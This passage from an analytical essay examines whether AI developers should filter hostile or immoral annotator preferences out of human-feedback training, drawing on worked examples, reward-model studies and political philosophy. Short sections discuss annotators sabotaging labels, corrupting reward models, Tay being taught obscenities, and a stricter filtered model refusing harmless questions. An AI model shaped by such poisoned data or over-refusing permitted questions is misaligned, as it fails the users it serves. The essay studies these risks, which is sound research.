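| None | 55 | 45 | +0.20 | 88% |
| Perfect | 30 | 45 | −0.41 | 2% |
| 80% caught, random mistakes | 32 | 40.5 | −0.24 | 9% |
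| 80% caught, mistakes all on people who rejected A | 35 | 37.5 | −0.07 | 33% |
| 80% caught, random mistakes, labels reversed instead of deleted | 36.5 | 63.5 | −0.55 | 0.4% |

B wins with either kind of mistake, but the model gives the contemptuous answer almost four times as often when the mistakes are one-sided as when they are random. For B to win, the filter has to catch more than 46% of the hostile labels if the mistakes are random, and more than 70% if they are one-sided.

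The last row of the table is based on work by Liu and colleagues, who tried swapping the winner and the loser in some discarded comparisons and returning them to the training data. Swapping them makes sense for a factual error, because if the wrong answer won, the right one should have. Reversing a hostile label is harder to defend, because it counts someone who preferred A as a supporter of B and pushes A's lead below the −0.41 it would have if the hostile annotators had never taken part.

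The same filter does worse if hostility is rare. If only 2% of 1,000 annotators were hostile, it would remove 16 hostile labels and 98 others, so about 86% of its removals would be mistakes. The filter would also be unnecessary, because A would get only about 41% of the labels without it.

### Feedback that could select for spite

Some researchers want to filter human feedback because an AI system might become spiteful by learning from it. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define an agent as spiteful if, at least in some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. Their definition includes vengefulness and ill will towards particular groups. If a system learns to imitate a person who often retaliates without gaining anything, a desire to retaliate could help it reproduce that person's behaviour.

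Macé and colleagues are mainly concerned about conflict between AI systems. Suppose each side would lose 10 units in a fight. A system that counts half of its opponent's loss as its own gain would have a net loss of only 5, so it would have less reason to settle. They suggest filtering the data that systems learn to imitate and telling the people who provide demonstrations how to avoid encouraging spite. They also suggest changing the training itself, for instance by selecting systems for how well they do rather than whether they beat the others.

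Spite is hard to filter out because Macé and colleagues want AI systems to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes. A demonstrator who refuses to deal with a cheat again may be vengeful, or may be protecting everyone else. The researchers say that developers need a clearer idea of what counts as strong evidence of spite, and tests that can detect it. A filter that removed every example of punishment might make the system easy to exploit. They think this risk is fairly small, partly because other agents may not know how spiteful a system is.

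Their notes on human behaviour suggest that the filter would make many mistakes. A general wish to do others great harm is rare, but people everywhere want to punish perceived wrongdoing. Much of what looks like spite in the data would therefore be a wish to punish, and some of it would be warranted, like the workers' wish to see the foreman dismissed for stealing their wages. Asking people about their motives might not help, because a review that Macé and colleagues cite found that people don't seem to think consciously about deterrence when they take revenge.

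Developers may not be able to make a misaligned system less spiteful. Even if filtering the data changes the system's goals early in training, it might not affect the goals it ends up with.

### Filters that laboratories already use

AI companies already filter preferences, often through written instructions. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. In *Introducing the Model Spec*, the company said it intended to use the first version as guidelines for researchers and AI trainers who work on human feedback. The guidelines included encouraging fairness and kindness and discouraging hate. An annotator who followed them would have to mark down a contemptuous answer even if he enjoyed it. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi's summary of the second version, lists a rule against hateful content directed at protected groups.

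OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec contains hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, and defaults, which they can. A request for help making a bomb conflicts with a hard rule. The rule against abusive language is a default, so the model can usually comply when a user asks to be insulted.

OpenAI acknowledges that deciding what is helpful and safe is "inherently value-laden", and that greater intelligence will not settle it. Anyone at the company can propose changes to the text, the public can comment, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final version. The company doesn't want its models to obey only instructions it considers good for society, because it would then be judging morality very broadly. Its hard rules still involve moral judgements, but in fewer cases.

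The models may not follow the written rules. OpenAI says training can lag behind the rules, teach behaviour that conflicts with them, or miss unusual situations. Anyone assessing the filter therefore has to test the models as well as read the rules.

Other companies have placed the filter elsewhere. According to Coyne, Anthropic let annotators in a 2022 study decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not remove people for disagreeing, though it banned a few for very poor work. In another 2022 study, DeepMind asked annotators whether responses broke specific rules, such as one against threatening statements. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' written rules, reports that Anthropic trains its Claude models against a "constitution" of behavioural principles. If a language model ranks responses by such principles, the rankings contain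 no annotator preferences to filter, though the principles can express the preferences of whoever wrote them.

Developers can also ask the public to write the principles. Coyne describes Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside group, chosen for example to be representative, selects them. Someone still has to decide who takes part and which proposals go forward. If a participant proposes that the chatbot should insult immigrants, the organisers can filter out the proposal or leave it in and rely on the other participants to reject it. Public comments on OpenAI's document are also filtered, since they change the text only if the staff approve.

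### Extension, evidence and authority

Whether developers may exclude an annotator depends partly on what they hired the annotator to do. Coyne distinguishes three roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

In the extension role, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. The designers can overrule or remove an annotator who departs from that judgement, whether the disagreement is about ethnic minorities or the length of answers. InstructGPT's researchers described their work this way, saying they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

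Annotators in the evidence role help developers find something out, such as whether a medication dose is correct. Only competence matters for that question. An annotator who despises asylum seekers may be an excellent pharmacist, and removing his labels on doses would waste good evidence.

Developers may also want to know what a community thinks, such as how many people find answer A offensive. If everyone does except the hostile quarter, the correct figure is 75%, but developers who remove the hostile annotators will report 100%. They can still decide that the hostile quarter's view should not affect how the chatbot behaves, but that is a moral decision about how to use the evidence. They could instead ask annotators to estimate what most people think, and remove only those who estimate badly.

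In the authority role, annotators resemble a small legislature. Their decisions give developers a reason to act because the annotators are a random, representative sample of the public and the developers have agreed to be guided by them. Removing annotators because of how they vote would mean the sample no longer represented the public. Coyne allows limits on their discretion, and says that a judgement about harm must at least reflect a reasonable view of what harm is. Developers could announce such limits in advance and apply them to the sample's decisions without removing any annotators.

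Coyne suggests different roles for annotators on different questions: evidence for factual accuracy and community standards of offensiveness, authority for political controversies, and mainly extension for matters of style. An answer about asylum seekers can raise all of these questions, so developers may have good reason to ignore an annotator's view on one of them but not on the others.

Coyne argues that developers cannot consistently combine extension with authority. Suppose a company recruits a representative sample, removes the hostile quarter and announces that the public prefers answer B. B has 60% of the remaining labels but had 45% of the original ones. Coyne compares such claims to "agency laundering", in which responsibility seems to pass to the annotators although the designers keep most of the control. The company may be right to prefer B, but it should say that it removed a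 quarter of the sample to reach that result.

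## What filtering annotators and labels has been found to do

Developers can drop annotators for unreliable answers without judging anyone's morals. The abstract of *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests, and shifted the average harm rating by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. The study's details suggest that both effects are smaller.

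### From non-attitudes to genuine preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues start from research on surveys. In 1964, Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers barely matched on several issues. Many of them had no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

In this account, annotators' answers lie on a spectrum. Developers learn nothing about an annotator's values from a non-attitude. They learn a little from a constructed preference, because the annotator forms it on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and might answer differently if the wording changed. A genuine preference tends to stay the same over time and across wordings. Some answers are measurement artefacts, as when an annotator misreads the task.

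The examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which some people scored the same chatbot reply more than once. One annotator gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could find that answer either balanced or evasive.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same reply differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These classifications depend on the researchers' view of what anyone could plausibly care about. They also can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the team looked only at scores that had changed.

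### Measuring inconsistency

The figures in the abstract come from a different dataset. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate 150 requests that a user might send to a chatbot, from 0 for completely benign to 100 for maximally harmful. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues couldn't check whether annotators repeated their answers. They grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

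inconsistency = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of that annotator's ratings in random groups of the same size

The ratio is near 0 when the annotator rates everything in the theme alike, and 1 when the annotator's ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated requests.

But a theme can contain both mild and alarming requests, which a careful annotator should rate differently. Suppose Nadia and Paul rate five requests about self-harm, ranging from a question about helplines to a demand for methods. Nadia gives them 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, and Paul gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. They rank the requests in the same order, but the variance is 50 for Nadia and 800 for Paul. If random groups have an average variance of 1,000 for each of them, their ratios are 0.05 and 0.8, so the filter would remove Paul long before Nadia.

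The 13-point figure is the difference between the average ratings of the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one raises the overall average by only half that difference, or about 6.6 points.

The researchers counted flipped verdicts by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each request and taking the majority's verdict, with 50 as the threshold for harmful. They report in the appendix that 17 verdicts flipped when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The total of 28 is 18.7% of 150 requests, so the figure in the abstract may combine the two comparisons. If so, removing the less consistent half flips about 11% of verdicts.

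Even that rate is probably higher than developers would see in ordinary data, because Li and colleagues chose many borderline requests, aiming to take 64% of all requests from the middle three of eleven harm levels. Ghafouri and colleagues also didn't train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say that whether filtering would improve one remains an open question.

### Whether the filter favours a moral view

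This filter tests validity, meaning whether an answer reflects a preference the annotator really has. A consistently cruel annotator would probably pass it, just as they would probably pass the rule that drops annotators who contradict themselves.

The filter still removes some moral views more than others. Annotators' inconsistency had a correlation of −0.65 with their average harm rating, so the filter tends to remove people who consider requests less harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable answers make the data more permissive. Nadia and Paul suggest that part of the correlation could come from how inconsistency is calculated, because strict annotators' ratings are near the top of the scale and have less room to vary within a harmful theme. Asking each annotator to rate some requests twice would help to settle this.

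Annotators can be permissive without being immoral. One request in the dataset asks which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. An annotator who rates it as harmless may be thinking of the doctors and researchers who need the answer. Developers who remove such annotators will get a stricter reward model, and perhaps a chatbot that refuses harmless questions more often.

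The filter doesn't seem to exclude any demographic group disproportionately. Race, gender, age, education, politics and several psychological measures explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency. The analysis covered only 97 annotators, so it could have missed small effects. It also included no measure of racial prejudice, so it doesn't show whether prejudiced annotators are more or less consistent than others.

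### Annotators' attitudes and their labels

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), the usual starting point on prejudice, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 online posts. Five of the posts were anti-Black, including one whose writer dislikes Black doctors and calls this a preference. The participants then answered questions about their attitudes, including some from a standard scale that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities.

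People who scored higher on this scale rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). The second correlation means that the scale accounts for about a third of the variation in people's average racism ratings for these posts. Sap and colleagues used three attention checks, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

In a second study, closer to ordinary labelling, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, and each post received six ratings. Racist beliefs were again linked to lower toxicity ratings for anti-Black posts. Across the two studies, annotators with racist beliefs were also more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Prejudice can therefore distort labels both by excusing insults to Black people and by penalising the way some Black people write.

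Sap and colleagues also tested Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. Its scores for anti-Black posts matched the ratings of people with strong racist beliefs more closely than the ratings of other people. Prejudiced training labels could explain this, but the researchers didn't retrain the detector without such labels, so the match may have another cause.

An annotator may give a post a low toxicity rating because they enjoy the insult, believe it, or fail to notice it, so a low rating doesn't establish a cruel preference. Annotators who thought offensive speech should be unrestricted also tended to give lower ratings, with correlations of −0.39 for offensiveness and −0.47 for racism. A filter that removed everyone who rated the posts leniently would remove people from all of these groups.

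In their later study, Li and colleagues found that annotators' traits explained 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% when they allowed traits to interact. Features of the requests explained 27%. The percentages for traits are much smaller than Sap and colleagues' result, but the two studies measured different things. Sap and colleagues averaged each person's ratings over five similar posts, whereas Li and colleagues tried to explain single ratings of very different requests.

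The two studies also found opposite political patterns. Conservatives rated anti-Black posts as less offensive in the older study, while liberals rated requests to a chatbot as less harmful in the newer one. Judging an insult is a different task from judging whether a chatbot should answer a question, so developers who removed lenient annotators would lose more conservatives on the first and more liberals on the second.

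### Noise, sabotage and sincere immoral preferences

Suppose three annotators all choose answer A, a well-written reply that is contemptuous of asylum seekers. One clicked without reading. Another chose it to damage the chatbot. The third read both answers and enjoyed the contempt. Their labels are identical, but the first is noise, the second is sabotage and the third reflects a sincere immoral preference.

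Random labels usually do less damage than consistently hostile ones. In the earlier example, the civil answer B led by 0.41 among the other 75 annotators, but 25 hostile annotators who always chose A put A 0.20 ahead. If those 25 had clicked at random instead, A would have received about 42.5 of the 100 labels, and B would still have led by 0.30. If they had been saboteurs who always chose A, they would have had exactly the same effect as 25 sincere bigots.

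*SAFER* (2025) trained a reward model on comparisons about safety, broke its internal activity down into features that people can interpret, and used those features to choose which training labels to alter or remove. Corrupting a small fraction of the labels made the reward model significantly less safe, and removing noisy labels improved it. Because the researchers chose which labels to corrupt, the experiment measures the damage that sabotage can do, but not how well a filter would catch a human saboteur.

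Filters differ in which of the three problems they can detect:

| Filter | Noise | Sabotage | Sincere immoral preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | Catch careless annotators | Miss a saboteur who reads carefully | Miss it |
| Repeated questions | Catch unstable answers | Miss a saboteur who sticks to a plan | Miss it if it is stable |
| Comparison with trusted labels | Catches many errors | Catches frequent false answers | Catches it only if the trusted labels go against it |
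| Questionnaire about attitudes | Misses it | Misses a saboteur who lies | Catches people who answer honestly |
| Rule against certain content | Catches some by accident | Catches it if it favours that content | Catches the label, whatever the motive |

OpenAI's screening of applicants and the Skywork team's checks both relied on trusted labels.

Sabotage is hard to distinguish from sincere hostility from labels alone. Developers could include some questions and tell annotators that the answers won't affect any model. A saboteur would have no reason to keep choosing the contemptuous answer on those questions, but someone who enjoys the contempt would. A saboteur who realised what the questions were for could still choose that answer to appear sincere.

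Developers also need different reasons for removing each kind of label. They can delete random clicks because these carry no information about what anyone wants, and they can exclude a saboteur for breaking the terms of the job. But the sincere annotator has done what they asked and reported his preference accurately, so they need a moral reason to ignore it. Successfully removing noise or sabotage therefore doesn't answer the circularity argument, which concerns only preferences that people really hold.

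### Relabelling harmful examples

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a moral filter. It introduces a method for finding which qualities annotators reward. A small neural network identifies recurring differences between the two responses in each comparison, and a language model describes each difference in words. A regression then estimates how much each quality changes a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

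Preferences about refusals can differ widely between datasets. On LMArena, where users compare chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered the win rate by 14 points. Developers often combine datasets, so a single reward model may learn from people with opposite views on refusals.

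Movva and colleagues then relabelled the harmful examples in the LMArena data. This raised the safety score on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, by 37% without reducing overall performance. The result is good evidence that developers can change a reward model by relabelling examples according to their content.

The relabelling is weaker evidence about immoral preferences because it targeted the content of the responses and didn't identify which users had cruel motives. A user who voted against a refusal may have wanted abuse, or may have been tired of refusals. The test may also favour the edited data, because a model trained to prefer refusals of harmful requests will do well wherever such refusals count as correct. A higher safety score also doesn't show that the model has become fairer to the people hostile users despise.

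### Side effects of training against harm

The Helpful and Harmless dataset shows another reason it is hard to infer motives from labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that crowdworkers collected part of the dataset by trying to provoke harmful responses and then choosing the more harmful of two. A worker who picked a racist insult was following the instructions, so a filter that removed people for choosing insults would have removed those who did the job properly.

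Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited this dataset by examining its contents and testing how it affects models' safety. They concluded that poor-quality data and a poorly defined concept of harm can lead models to treat demographic groups differently in their safety behavior.

Reward models can also learn to penalise any mention of a group that people often insult. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten publicly available reward models to score every token (a word or word fragment) in each model's vocabulary as an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Some vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens and others about 256,000. In one model, words for love and wonder scored above 4, while "blacks" scored −9.25, the same as "pathologist" and almost as low as "killers".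 Across their analyses, they found that the models systematically undervalued references to gay people, Black people and Jews.

Christian and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training may have caused this, though they didn't test the explanation. For example, suppose 100 comparisons each pair an insult that names a group with a bland reply that names nobody, and the bland reply wins 80 of them. A reward model based only on whether a response named the group would score responses that did ln(80/20), or about 1.39, lower than those that didn't. Respectful answers that named the group would receive the same penalty.

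A moral filter could make the problem worse. If the developers delete 15 of the 20 labels that favoured the insults, the penalty for naming the group rises to ln(80/5), or about 2.77. The effect should be smaller in real reward models, which respond to much more than a single word. Developers could counteract it by adding comparisons in which a respectful answer that names the group beats a worse one that doesn't.

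The bias may also start before anyone collects labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured words related to agency, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words related to communion, or connection with others. The underlying language models already leaned the same way. This part of the work didn't trace the scores for ethnic or religious groups, but those scores could have a similar origin, in which case filtering annotators wouldn't remove the cause.

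Measurements of such bias can also depend on how the test sentences are presented. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models using different templates for the sentences. For two models, the score comparing stereotypes with anti-stereotypes changed sign, so a model that seemed to favour stereotypes under one template seemed to reject them under another. The score changed only slightly for the other three. One-word answers to an odd question are similarly weak evidence of how a reward model would judge a full conversation.

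### An experiment that would compare the filters

No known published study removes annotators for hostile attitudes and compares the resulting reward models. Researchers could run one by recruiting a large and varied group of annotators, including members of a minority that some of the others dislike. They would measure everyone's attitudes weeks before the labelling, to make the purpose less obvious, and repeat some comparisons to measure consistency. The contemptuous answer should be better written in half of the pairs.

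The researchers would then train reward models on different versions of the data:

- all the labels
- the labels left after removing the most hostile annotators
- the labels left after removing the same number of the least consistent annotators
- the labels left after removing the same number of annotators at random
- the labels left after deleting every one that favours contempt

Removing annotators at random would show how much of any change comes from having less data. The researchers should also repeat the training with at least two pretrained language models, in case the results depend on what a model had already learned.

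To avoid judging a filter by the annotators it kept, the researchers would have to state a moral standard in advance and ask other people, including members of the minority, to apply it to test questions. They should also test respectful answers that name the minority, harmless questions that a strict model might refuse, and unrelated topics such as cooking, with several wordings for each.

The experiment should go on to train a language model with each reward model, because small differences in reward can greatly change the trained model's answers. Suppose 5% of annotators are hostile and always choose A, while the rest choose it 40% of the time. Most labels favor B with or without the filter. But if the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and the penalty for drifting from it is low (β = 0.1), the trained model gives A 5.6% of the time without the filter and 1.7% with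 it.

If deleting contemptuous labels worked as well as removing hostile annotators, developers would not need to ask annotators about their attitudes. Removing annotators would be easier to justify if it also improved the chatbot's answers in cases where none of the training pairs contained open contempt. For example, it might make the chatbot as helpful to an asylum seeker filling in a housing form as it is to anyone else.

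## Constraining results or agreeing on principles instead

Filters on annotators and labels act before the reward model combines people's preferences. Designers could instead count everyone's preferences and forbid some of the results. They would have to make a moral judgement about which results to forbid, but not about anyone's motives.

### Filtering inputs or outputs

Goodin distinguishes input filters, which exclude certain desires from consideration, from output filters, which rule out certain options however many people want them. His main example of an output filter is a legal right. A constitution that protects a minority from expulsion stops the government from expelling them, even though people may still want it to.

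The two kinds of filter can lead to different decisions even if both work perfectly. Suppose a town needs an incinerator and has two possible sites, one beside a disliked minority's neighbourhood. The town's constitution forbids persecution but allows an incinerator at either site, since somebody has to live near it. Residents have ordinary interests, such as cost and traffic, and some also want the minority to get the smoke.

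| Site | Ordinary interests | Spite | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the minority | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Elsewhere | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The constitution permits both sites, so the one beside the minority wins by 12 to 10. If an input filter removed the spite, the other site would win by 10 to 8. Any spite above 2 units changes the result, and the minority would struggle to prove the spite because the town can also point to ordinary reasons for the site.

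The town could also forbid the site beside the minority. But Goodin points out that excluding every option that might attract perverse preferences also stops people from acting on their decent preferences about those options. Suppose the site beside the minority were safer for everyone and received 11 units from ordinary interests. A town using an input filter would choose that site, but a town that had banned it would have to send the smoke somewhere worse.

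A court could instead strike down any decision that spite had changed. This would give the same results as the input filter, but the judges would need the same information about motives to work out what the town would have chosen without the spite. Dworkin's rights require less information because they forbid whole kinds of decision that are likely to come from external preferences, but choosing a site for an incinerator is not usually one of those kinds.

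Output filters work better than input filters against people who do harm without ill will. White applicants who want Black rivals excluded only to reduce competition would pass a filter for malice, but a right to equal consideration would block the exclusion whatever their motive. Designers can use both kinds of filter, and Goodin accepts output filters as a second line of defence.

Rights can raise a problem of circularity too. A common defence of rights is that the state should not interfere in purely private acts. Goodin points out that almost every act affects someone else, so if "private" means affecting nobody else, rights would protect almost nothing. John Stuart Mill avoided this by calling an act private if it doesn't affect the interests of others that ought to count as rights. But then we have to know what rights people have before we can tell which acts are private, so we can't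 use privacy to establish those rights. Goodin finds it more plausible to base rights on respect for people as agents with their own projects, which is a moral premise that doesn't come from adding up what people want.

### Training with a limit on cost

Developers can apply an output constraint during training by adding a cost model, which scores how harmful each response is. The developers then look for the language model that does best on

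average reward, provided that average cost ≤ d

where d is a limit they have chosen. One common method sets a price, λ, for each unit of cost and trains the language model on

reward − λ × cost

The training procedure increases the weight on cost when the average cost is above the limit and reduces it, though never below zero, when the average is below the limit. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model still applies.

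Without a limit, the trained model gives A, the contemptuous answer about asylum seekers, 88% of the time if the penalty for drifting is low (β = 0.1). Suppose A scores 1 on the measure being limited, the civil answer scores 0, and the average score can be at most 0.05. The deduction for giving A then settles at about 0.5, which turns A's lead of 0.20 into a deficit of about 0.3, and the model gives A 5% of the time. The developers don't have to find the hostile annotators. Even if 90% of labels favoured A, the deduction would rise to about 2.5 and the model would still give A 5% of the time.

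A limit on average harm can still allow the harm to be concentrated on one group. If 4% of users' questions are about asylum seekers, a limit of 0.05 on the average across all questions lets the model answer every one of those with contempt. To prevent this, developers have to set separate limits for particular subjects or groups, and so decide which ones need them.

The incinerator problem can also recur. Suppose an asylum seeker asks for help with a housing form, and annotators compare a thorough reply with a curt one. Both are polite, so both have a cost of zero. If the annotators split over the curt reply as they did over answer A, the curt reply gets the higher reward, and the cost limit does not prevent this.

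The limit also needs a zero point. Comparisons fix only the differences between scores, so a limit of 0.05 means nothing if annotators only say which of two responses is more harmful. Someone has to mark particular responses as acceptable or unacceptable, and much of the moral judgement is made in doing so. The rest is made in deciding which harms to include, how to weigh them and how much harm to allow.

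If the annotators who enjoy contempt also judge what is acceptable, the cost model may learn not to penalise contempt. For judgements of harm, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing annotators from the people most affected, or even giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. They defend the first option partly because people who suffer a harm tend to know more about it. The second option is risky without a further standard, because the strongest objection to a civil answer about asylum seekers could come from someone who hates them.

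The constraint also works differently depending on whether developers remove forbidden responses before or after scoring, because a forbidden response that is scored can change which permitted response wins. Suppose 55 annotators rank a refusal first, a mild tease second and an ethnic joke last, while 45 rank the tease first, the ethnic joke second and the refusal last. If the developers remove the ethnic joke before scoring, the refusal wins by 55 to 45. If they remove it afterwards, the tease wins, because it averages 72.5% (45% against the refusal and 100% against the ethnic joke) and the refusal averages 55%.

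Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, describe a decision process with a similar constraint. (This is Kevin Baum, not the Seth Baum whose work on social choice appeared earlier.) A machine first identifies the morally relevant features of each option, then works out which options are permissible. Only then does it choose among the permissible options, and it can consider users' preferences or efficiency in doing so.

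Their example is an automated moderator deciding whether to remove a post with the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack. Removing it protects children but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up serves history and public access but raises concerns about the child's dignity. If the rule permits any option with at least two considerations in its favour, the moderator has to leave the photograph up. If one consideration against an option is enough to forbid it, the moderator can neither remove the post nor leave it up, and the designers need a fallback, such as asking a person. The facts are the same under both rules, so the result depends on a moral choice about thresholds.

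### Agreeing on norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should follow norms suited to its role, negotiated by the people it affects, rather than aim to satisfy aggregate preferences. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which include learning what the user wants and respecting other people. If Ben is angry and wants his neighbour humiliated, a good assistant might try to talk him out of it, and might refuse if he asked it to harm the neighbour directly. The assistant can follow these norms without anyone first filtering out Ben's preference.

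People make the moral judgement when they negotiate the norms, before the assistant learns anything about Ben. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people can agree on a set of norms far more easily than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences. This is plausible for norms against fraud or threats, because almost everyone wants protection from them, but less so for norms that protect a small minority with little to offer in return.

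There are two accounts of what makes an agreement on principles fair. On the first, it may be enough that everyone gains compared with a fair starting position. Suppose a town already bars 50 people from its swimming pool and offers to admit them one morning a week for a high fee. Both sides could gain compared with the current ban, but the 50 would lose compared with an open pool, so the negotiators first have to decide which starting position is fair. On the second account, the agreement must be one that nobody can reasonably reject, so the negotiators have to decide whether disliking one's neighbours is a reasonable ground for refusing to share the pool. Either decision serves the same purpose as filtering out immoral preferences.

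Negotiations can also fail. In that case, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree to, but those norms depend on whether the imagined negotiators keep their hostility. They also suggest that groups who disagree can each run their own system if it has little effect on anyone else. A chatbot that helps its owners write abuse about their neighbours would not meet that condition.

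### Fair principles

Gabriel thinks designers can look for principles that people with different reasonable beliefs about value can accept as fair, without having to discover the true moral theory. If "reasonable" excludes the belief that some ethnic groups deserve less, this approach already applies a moral filter before anyone looks for agreement.

Harsanyi and Rawls both imagine people choosing without knowing who they will be. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, points out that this uncertainty alone doesn't determine what they choose. Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being anyone, maximises expected utility and ends up a utilitarian. Rawls's choosers secure equal basic liberties first, and then allow only inequalities that benefit the least advantaged.

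The two devices give opposite results for the swimming pool. If hostile gains count, a chooser of Harsanyi's kind has a 95% chance of gaining 0.6 units from the exclusion and a 5% chance of losing 10. The exclusion is then worth

0.95 × 0.6 − 0.05 × 10 = +0.07

so he accepts it. A chooser who looks first at the worst position anyone could end up in compares a loss of 10 with no loss, and rejects it. Rawls also hides from the choosers their own conception of a good life, so none of them can bargain on behalf of a hostility they might turn out to have. The moral judgement therefore lies in what the choosers know and how they treat risk, and designers have to make it before they consult anyone's preferences.

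Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, objects to a similar move by Rawls, who kept contested claims about ethical truth out of political justification because reasonable people disagree about them. He argues that what respect we owe to reasonable disagreement is itself an ethical question, so we still have to take a stand on what is true in ethics. If he is right, fair principles are not morally neutral. But designers who start from fairness still need fewer contested premises than those who start from a complete moral theory, because people can agree that everyone deserves a hearing without agreeing about religion or the good life.

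### Plural values and richer evidence

Tasioulas rejects the maximisation of preferences because a large enough crowd of bloodthirsty Romans could outweigh the wish of a few Christians not to be fed to the lions. He also thinks ethics has to ask what our preferences should be. His alternative, which he calls humanistic ethics, has three parts:

- There are many values, such as friendship, justice and mercy, and no common scale for all of them.
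- Procedures matter as well as results. A robot judge might give less biased sentences than a human one, but something valuable in the relationship between citizens would be lost.
- People should take part in decisions, partly because doing so affirms their status as free and equal citizens.

This approach requires moral judgement throughout, from choosing the relevant values to deciding who makes the final choice. The first and third parts also suggest treating a hostile preference differently from the person who holds it. Justice is a reason to save the Christians, and equal citizenship is a reason to let the spectators vote on other matters. Together, these reasons favour ruling out a vote on throwing the Christians to the lions over taking the vote away from the spectators.

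Developers would find it hard to turn humanistic ethics into a reward model, since a single score puts every value on one scale. A separate cost limit fits humanistic ethics somewhat better, because developers can set it without first deciding how much helpfulness would make up for one insult. Training still assigns cost a weight, λ, relative to helpfulness, but only to enforce the limit.

Some researchers want to collect richer evidence than people's choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and they want AI systems to learn the evaluative concepts people use. This would help when annotators choose the same label for different reasons. If two annotators choose the contemptuous answer about asylum seekers, one might explain that it is clearly written and the other that it puts those people in their place. Developers could then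 count the first reason and ignore the second. They would still need a standard for that moral judgement, which they would make after collecting the evidence and before combining it.

Neuman likewise treats preferences as evidence rather than as the final standard for alignment. He asks whether a language model trained on the writing of people with many different identities could come close to an impartial view. But he warns that a model that regularly invokes rights, tolerance and equality may have picked up a particular outlook, such as cosmopolitan liberalism, from its training. That outlook may be defensible, but calling it unbiased would make one historical morality the neutral baseline for judging all others. Developers who use a language model to decide which reasons count would adopt its outlook, perhaps without knowing what it is.

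### Who may set the standard

Someone has to write the norms, choose the annotators for the cost model or decide which reasons are acceptable. Consulting the public doesn't remove this power, because designers must first answer Baum's questions about standing (whose views count), measurement and aggregation, and each answer can change the result.

If a self-driving car learns how fast to drive from its passengers, the preferences of people who breathe its exhaust aren't counted. Baum cites a study that found the energy efficiency of such cars varies by 13% depending on how developers program them. Elections also usually exclude children, though about a quarter of the world's people are under 15. The way preferences are measured matters too. An environmentalist who drives fast will seem to prefer speed if the car learns from her driving, but efficiency if it learns from her answers about how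 she ought to drive.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users, and a small number of them taught it obscenities by talking to it repeatedly. Baum suggests that giving each person an equal say might have worked better. Tay's method of aggregation favoured the most persistent users, whether or not Microsoft intended a moral view. Leaving hateful preferences in the data is therefore also a decision about whose views should have influence, and designers are as responsible for it as they would be for filtering those preferences out.

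Baum concludes that these decisions can matter more than whether designers consult society or program in their own moral view. He is right that neither approach is neutral. But he also accepts that consulting people can reduce how much designers impose their own views, which is an important difference. A company that decides who may vote on a chatbot's rules has a lot of power over the result, but less than one that writes all the rules itself.

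Baum and Slavkovik argue that replacing moral reasoning with the aggregation of people's views only moves the moral questions, often to places where they are hard to see, such as inside a learned model. For example, treating every participant alike is not neutral, because some decisions belong to particular people. Someone who thinks nudity is wrong may want her phone to block it. If the manufacturer asked millions of users what is acceptable and applied the answer to her phone, it would override her in her own affairs. Designers therefore have to decide, before counting any votes, which questions a vote may settle.

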